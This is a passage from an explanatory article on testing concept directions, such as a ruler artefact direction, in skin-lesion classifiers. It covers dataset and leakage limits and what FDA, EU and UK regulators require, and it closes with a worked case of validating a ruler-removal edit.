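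Balancing works only for features that someone has labelled. Bissoto and colleagues describe networks trained on images in which a black box hid the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. These networks still separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 for whole images. When the researchers also replaced the area outside the lesion with an average background, the AUC for the hidden lesions fell to 0.60. Much of the signal therefore came from the surroundings, although none of the seven labelled artefacts correlated strongly with the diagnosis. In the 2020 paper, the researchers suspect subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. A concept direction could represent one of these differences, and no one would have the labels to check.

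### Missing signs, patients and scanners

Artefacts are the only medical concepts in *SWORDBENCH*, so its scores may be a poor guide to performance on clinical signs. A ruler has sharp lines and looks similar in every clinic, while an irregular pigment network varies between patients. Clinical signs also seem to be harder to find. Bissoto and colleagues note that the best entry in the ISIC 2018 contest for outlining five such signs reached an overlap of only about 0.3 with the experts' outlines, where 1 is perfect. Adding these signs to the benchmark would require little new labelling, since experts have already outlined them in the same photographs, but some signs would probably have too few examples.

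The photographs also come from few places. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined 29 public sets and found 1,135,082 unique images. ISIC supplied about 42% of them, and 85% of that share came from the 2024 challenge, mostly from American institutions. The 2020 images came mainly from Australia and the 2019 images mainly from a hospital in Barcelona.

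Fitzpatrick17k, the source of the SkinCon photographs, covers a wider range of skin tones but still has few images of dark skin. In a cleaned version, Abhishek and colleagues had 5,340 images for training on only the two lightest skin types and 935 for training on only the two darkest. Fitzpatrick17k's skin-tone labels are also unreliable. Of 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images, almost all of them true duplicates, 803 had mismatched labels.

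An average score can hide a failure on a small group. Suppose a direction detects 95% of ulcers on light skin and 70% on dark skin. If 5% of the ulcers are on dark skin, its overall sensitivity is still 93.75%. Reporting each group separately is easy, but a group with only 20 ulcers would have a very wide confidence interval. Unreliable skin-tone labels would also put some images in the wrong group, making the gap look smaller.

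Rare diseases have the same problem. ISIC 2019 has 12,875 training images of ordinary moles, but only 239 of dermatofibroma, a harmless growth in the skin, and 253 of vascular lesions. That is enough to estimate a rough direction, but too few to test whether an edit harms patients with these conditions in each clinic or age group.

Testing on a second collection is the easiest way to cover more equipment, but the collection must contain the concept being tested. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, for example, has no gel borders or patches. Bissoto and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that researchers rarely record the same image with different devices, except in studies of that problem. A lower score on the second collection could therefore be due to differences in the camera, the patients or the choice of cases.

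### No clean copy of the same lesion

Photographs of other lesions are a poor substitute for copies of the same photographs without rulers. Suppose a head is 70% accurate on photographs with rulers and 85% accurate on photographs of other lesions without rulers, and removing the ruler direction raises the first figure to 80%. These figures give a steering disparity, the share of lost accuracy still missing, of one third, but that value depends on how hard the lesions beside the rulers are to classify.

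| Accuracy on the same lesions without rulers | Steering disparity |
|---|---|
| 78% | −0.25 |
| 85% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.50 |

A researcher who uses the other photographs as the reference would report 0.33. But if the lesions beside rulers are harder than average, the first row may be the right one. In that case, the edited images would do better than clean ones, which would mean the edit changed something besides the ruler. A larger sample of unrelated photographs can't show which row applies.

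Real pairs may exist among the repeated photographs that caused leakage in DermaMNIST. HAM10000 has 1,956 lesions with at least two images, and Abhishek and colleagues found that some of the least similar images of one lesion differ in artefacts such as gel bubbles and rulers. A researcher would have to label the artefacts and match the images. The pairs wouldn't be exact, since the zoom and angle often change too, but the patient, lesion and diagnosis would stay the same. As a control, the researcher could measure how much h changes between two photographs of the same lesion without rulers.

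Pasting an artefact onto a clean image gives a pair of images that differ only in that artefact. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* pasted dark corners onto clean photographs and found that adding them to training images made a network better at recognising lesions that weren't melanomas. But artificial corners may be easier to remove than real ones, and simulated and generated pairs carry the same risk.

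### Images that the backbone has already seen

A backbone's training data may already include the images used to test a concept direction. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that CLIP's developers found overlaps of up to 21.5% between its training images and common test sets. Estimates for LAION-400M, a public collection used to train similar models, range from 1% to 5%. These figures are for general image sets, so they don't show how many skin images or X-rays a particular backbone was trained on. But public medical archives are on the internet, where developers collect training images for such backbones.

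The effect on a score may be modest. If a direction correctly classifies 95% of images the model saw in training and 85% of those it didn't, a 21.5% overlap between the test and training images raises its accuracy from 85% to about 87%. Model makers often conclude that the effect on their evaluations is minimal, but *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* calls for independent checks because people later use the models for many other tasks. The risk is probably greater for medical vision-language models, since their training text may name the sign being tested.

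If the makers released the training images, searching them for copies of the test images would show directly whether the models had trained on any. The search would take a lot of computing, though, and a perceptual hash would raise many false alarms on medical scans. Testing on newer images avoids the search. CLIP dates from 2021 and SigLIP from 2023, so neither is likely to have trained on the 401,059 images of the ISIC 2024 challenge. However, those are small crops from whole-body photographs, not dermatoscope images, so a lower score on them could come from the change in image type. They would also need concept labels. The cleanest test would use new dermatoscope images that a hospital keeps private, but other researchers couldn't check the result.

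## What do these tests leave unproven about a medical device?

Even on flawless images, a concept-direction test leaves most of the case for a medical device unproven. It can show that a model represents rulers, and sometimes that a ruler changes the diagnosis, but not how many melanomas the finished product will miss in a clinic that didn't supply its training images. Regulators mainly want evidence about such results, and the US, EU and UK documents discussed below don't call for manufacturers to test internal concepts. Concept tests are still worth doing because they can uncover a shortcut that an accuracy test on images similar to the training images would miss.

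### What regulators want to see

Assurance means the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe and effective for a stated use. In the US, the maker of a skin-lesion classifier can't avoid medical device rules by calling it decision support. The exemption for decision-support software excludes programs that analyse medical images, according to *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

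The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the evidence it wants in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The recommendations are not binding, and the final version may differ. The final version was on the agency's "B-list" for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

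The draft uses the word "validation" differently from most machine-learning papers. Researchers often use it for the stage at which they tune a model. For the FDA, it means objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A good score on a "validation set" may therefore be no validation at all in the regulator's sense. The FDA recommends that manufacturers provide evidence on these points:

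- **Intended use:** who will use the device, on which patients, in what setting, and how the result will affect care.
- **Version:** how the released model differs from the tested one, and whether the difference could affect safety.
- **Accuracy at the chosen cut-off:** figures such as sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, compared with targets that the manufacturer set in advance.
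- **New hospitals:** results on images from sites that supplied no development data. The draft suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
- **Subgroups:** separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment, such as the brand of camera.
- **Use by clinicians:** for software that helps doctors interpret images, usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software.
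- **Monitoring:** a way to notice when changes in patients, images or users make the device less accurate.

Many manufacturers only have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in those applications, but manufacturers must still monitor performance and report deaths and serious injuries.

None of these recommendations calls for testing internal concepts. The closest is a request to describe the model's architecture and features. If a device shows explanations to its users, the manufacturer should test those too, because a badly designed explanation can mislead them. The draft also asks manufacturers to name the dataset behind any pretrained model. That would be awkward for a product built on CLIP, since OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images.

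The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions must state the system's level of accuracy. Many AI medical devices are high-risk under the Act, although these requirements did not yet apply to them in October 2026. The article on accuracy and robustness does not require developers to test internal concepts.

In 2021, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The principles cover independent test data, monitoring and the joint performance of doctor and software, but not a model's internal concepts. US and UK officials are still working out how to regulate generative AI, as the professional society RAPS reports in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

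In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests evaluating generative AI devices somewhat like doctors. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages, benchmark tests and then confirmation in clinical conditions. The FDA paper sets no policy, but if the agency adopted this approach for models that draft radiology reports, it would judge them mainly by the reports they write.

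### What a concept test can add

A concept-direction test can contribute to each part of this case. For most rows of the table, it helps the manufacturer decide what to examine, but the result has to come from a study of patients or users.

| What the manufacturer has to show | What a concept-direction test can contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The device suits its stated use and patients | A list of signs and artefacts that the model represents, for comparison with what doctors look for | Evidence that the output improves the intended decision for those patients |
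| The released version matches the tested one | A quick check that both versions give the same images the same concept scores | Tests of everything else, including image processing and the display |
| Accuracy is adequate at the cut-off | A warning that an artefact moves the output | Sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals |
| The device works in new hospitals | An estimate of which artefacts are more common there | Results on those hospitals' patients, with confirmed diagnoses |
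| It works in every important subgroup | Labels for groups nobody recorded, such as photographs with rulers | Enough patients in each group, and reliable records of age, sex and skin tone |
| Clinicians can use it safely | Material for an explanation on the screen | A reader study, and a test of whether the explanation misleads |
| It stays safe after release | An early sign that the images have changed | Confirmed diagnoses that show whether accuracy has changed |

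The missing evidence is usually harder to collect. A researcher can compute concept scores for 10,000 archived photographs in an afternoon, but a reader study needs doctors' time, and confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy.

### Models, products and closed doors

Most published tests examined systems simpler than a medical device. *SWORDBENCH*, for example, tested small heads on frozen general-purpose backbones. A marketed skin device may also crop the photograph, reject blurred images, combine several models and turn a score into advice. A direction that works well in DINOv2 is little evidence about a device with a different backbone, and no evidence about the device's cropping or advice.

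Repeating the test on the product requires its representations h, but hospitals usually receive only the final output. Sometimes the manufacturer has limited access too. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative devices run on another company's foundation model, with little information about its training data or architecture.

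A supplier's update can also make an existing direction useless. Suppose a manufacturer removes the ruler direction (0.6, 0.8), but the updated backbone represents rulers along (0.8, −0.6). The two directions are perpendicular, so the old edit would leave the ruler information intact and remove something else. The manufacturer would have to find the direction again after every update, which it can't do if the supplier provides no access to h or doesn't announce the update.

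Hospitals can still test for a shortcut without access to the model's internals. They can photograph the same moles with and without a ruler and compare the model's results. For a known artefact, this is better evidence than a concept direction, because it measures the effect on the actual product and doesn't depend on finding the right direction. But somebody has to suspect rulers first. Searching thousands of concepts, as Janizek and colleagues did, requires access to the model's activations. A manufacturer could let an outside evaluator run such a search on the manufacturer's servers, without handing over the model.

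### Does explanation matter if the results are good?

The best argument for concept tests is that a product can pass a reasonable accuracy test while relying on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of melanomas photographed with a ruler but only 70% of those photographed without one. If its manufacturer tests it on 200 melanomas from specialist clinics, 80% of them photographed with a ruler, it would detect about 180, or 90%.

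| Where doctors use the device | Melanomas with a ruler | Share of melanomas found |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinics in the test | 80% | 90% |
| General practices | 10% | 72.5% |

The 90% result is accurate for the specialist clinics, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. Adding more clinics of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not reveal the problem. In a nearly identical example, the FDA draft names rulers in melanoma photographs as a possible confounder and warns that a false pattern is particularly hard to identify when the test images also contain it.

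A ruler direction could reveal the problem by sorting the test photographs into two groups. The device would find 152 of the 160 melanomas photographed with a ruler (95%) and 28 of the 40 photographed without one (70%). Even with only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the second group is about 55% to 82%, well below the first group's result. A person could sort 200 photographs by hand just as well, so the direction saves effort mainly when there are thousands of images or many possible artefacts.

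Those who put clinical validation first can reply that the real mistake was testing in the wrong clinics. A manufacturer that intends to sell to general practices should test there, and that study would show the 72.5% without using concept directions. Medicine also accepts treatments without a full explanation of how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but researchers didn't discover how it relieves pain until the 1970s.

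The comparison with aspirin is limited because a model that relies on rulers in photographs can fail as soon as a clinic changes how it takes them, whereas aspirin's effect on the body doesn't depend on the hospital's camera. No study can include every future clinic, so knowing why a model succeeds helps predict where it will fail.

The decision to use a device should still rest ultimately on clinical validation. Good results in the intended patients can justify using a device that nobody fully understands, provided that somebody keeps checking those results. If a device misses too many melanomas, a convincing explanation of how it works can't justify using it. Concept tests can also give false reassurance. In a study by Storås and colleagues, the concept directions for instruments showed no significant effect, although pasting an endoscope tube into images changed many diagnoses.

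The two kinds of evidence are most useful in sequence. A manufacturer can search for shortcuts early, while retraining is still cheap, and then design the clinical study to include enough patients for whom each suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer. The clinical study should not be made smaller because the search found nothing.

### A steered model is a changed model

Removing a direction changes the head's input, so earlier accuracy results no longer apply to the product. US quality rules require manufacturers to validate a design change, or verify it where appropriate, before introducing it. Editing one vector is a design change, even though it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

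The manufacturer also needs new test images. Suppose its team finds from the test set that the model fails on photographs with rulers, removes the ruler direction, and measures an improvement on the same set. The team has then used the test images to choose the edit. The FDA's draft includes a warning against adjusting a model in response to test results, which is part of the reason the FDA asks which version the manufacturer tested.

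How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on which images the software edits. If it edits every image, any diagnosis could change. If it edits only photographs in which a detector finds a ruler, the output for all other photographs stays the same, and the earlier results still apply to them. The new study can then concentrate on photographs that trigger the detector, including those without a ruler, because the detector will sometimes respond to a hair or a scale bar.

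Bareeva and colleagues suggested a version in which a doctor decides case by case whether to suppress the artefact. The manufacturer would then need results for both settings, and evidence that doctors choose sensibly between them. A doctor who expects a lesion to be benign might switch settings to get that result.

A change that requires new validation doesn't always require a new application. Some changes need no new authorisation, and manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve others in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan describes the future changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

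A plan for the ruler edit might allow the manufacturer to recalculate v every year with photographs from new clinics. It could require a new, untouched test set each time and block the release if sensitivity fell by more than an agreed amount. The manufacturer would still have to test each routine update, but wouldn't need to submit a new application for it. The plan would have to describe the change beforehand, so a plan about rulers might not cover ink markings discovered two years later.

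### One case: removing the ruler

Suppose a company sells software that analyzes dermatoscope photographs in general practice and advises whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The company discovers that rulers in the photographs raise the malignancy score, so it adds a ruler detector with an AUC of 0.98. When the detector flags a ruler, the software replaces the photograph's score along v with the average for photographs without rulers. On photographs with pasted rulers, this edit restores most of the accuracy lost to the rulers.

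This is a promising start, and better evidence than most of the published skin experiments provide. A reviewer would still need:

1. The exact backbone version, direction, detector cut-off and replacement value, with evidence that the company chose them without looking at the test images.
2. Photographs of the same moles with and without a real ruler, to check that the edit restores the score of the clean photograph.
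3. Sensitivity and specificity before and after the edit on the same patients, reported separately for photographs with and without rulers.
4. Results from general practices that supplied no development images, including some with unfamiliar rulers.
5. Results by skin tone, age, type of melanoma and camera.
6. A reader study in which general practitioners decide on referrals with and without the edited software.
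7. A plan for monitoring the detector and the accuracy of the advice after release.

The company can't replace the sensitivity figures with an AUC. Suppose that, among photographs with rulers, melanoma scores are normally distributed around 2 and benign scores around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off of 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. If the edit lowers all these scores by 0.4, the AUC stays at 0.92, but sensitivity falls to 73%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 would restore the sensitivity. However, if photographs without rulers originally had the same score distributions, the lower cut-off would raise their false alarm rate from 16% to 27%, because the edit didn't lower their scores.

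The comparison also needs many more melanomas than the public sets contain. Suppose the edit changes the advice for 6% of melanomas beside rulers, half for the better and half for the worse. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall in sensitivity, the company needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.06 / 0.05² ≈ 190

melanomas with a ruler. The test part of the ISIC trap set has 13 malignant images with one. Simulated or pasted rulers could help with early checks, but the FDA expects a manufacturer that submits synthetic data to explain how it made them and why they suit the purpose.

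The company could avoid the edit by rejecting photographs with rulers and asking for new ones, but the FDA draft describes how such a filter can make a device look better than it is. Suppose the filter rejects 250 of 1,000 photographs, including 40 of the 100 melanomas, and the software finds 54 of the remaining 60. Its sensitivity appears to be 90%, but if the doctors never take second photographs, the software has found only 54% of all the melanomas. The reviewer would therefore want to know what happened to the patients whose photographs the filter rejected.

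After release, the company could track how often the ruler detector responds. A sudden rise might mean that a clinic has started to measure more lesions, or that a new camera lens is causing false detections. The rise would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show whether the software is missing cancers.

Biopsy results alone can't show that either, because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that they or the software find suspicious. If the edit makes the software dismiss some melanomas, many of those patients will go home without a biopsy, and another clinic may discover the error months later. To detect such errors early, the company would have to arrange follow-up for a random sample of patients whom the software advised against referring. If one in 500 of those patients had a missed melanoma, a sample of 1,500 would include about three.
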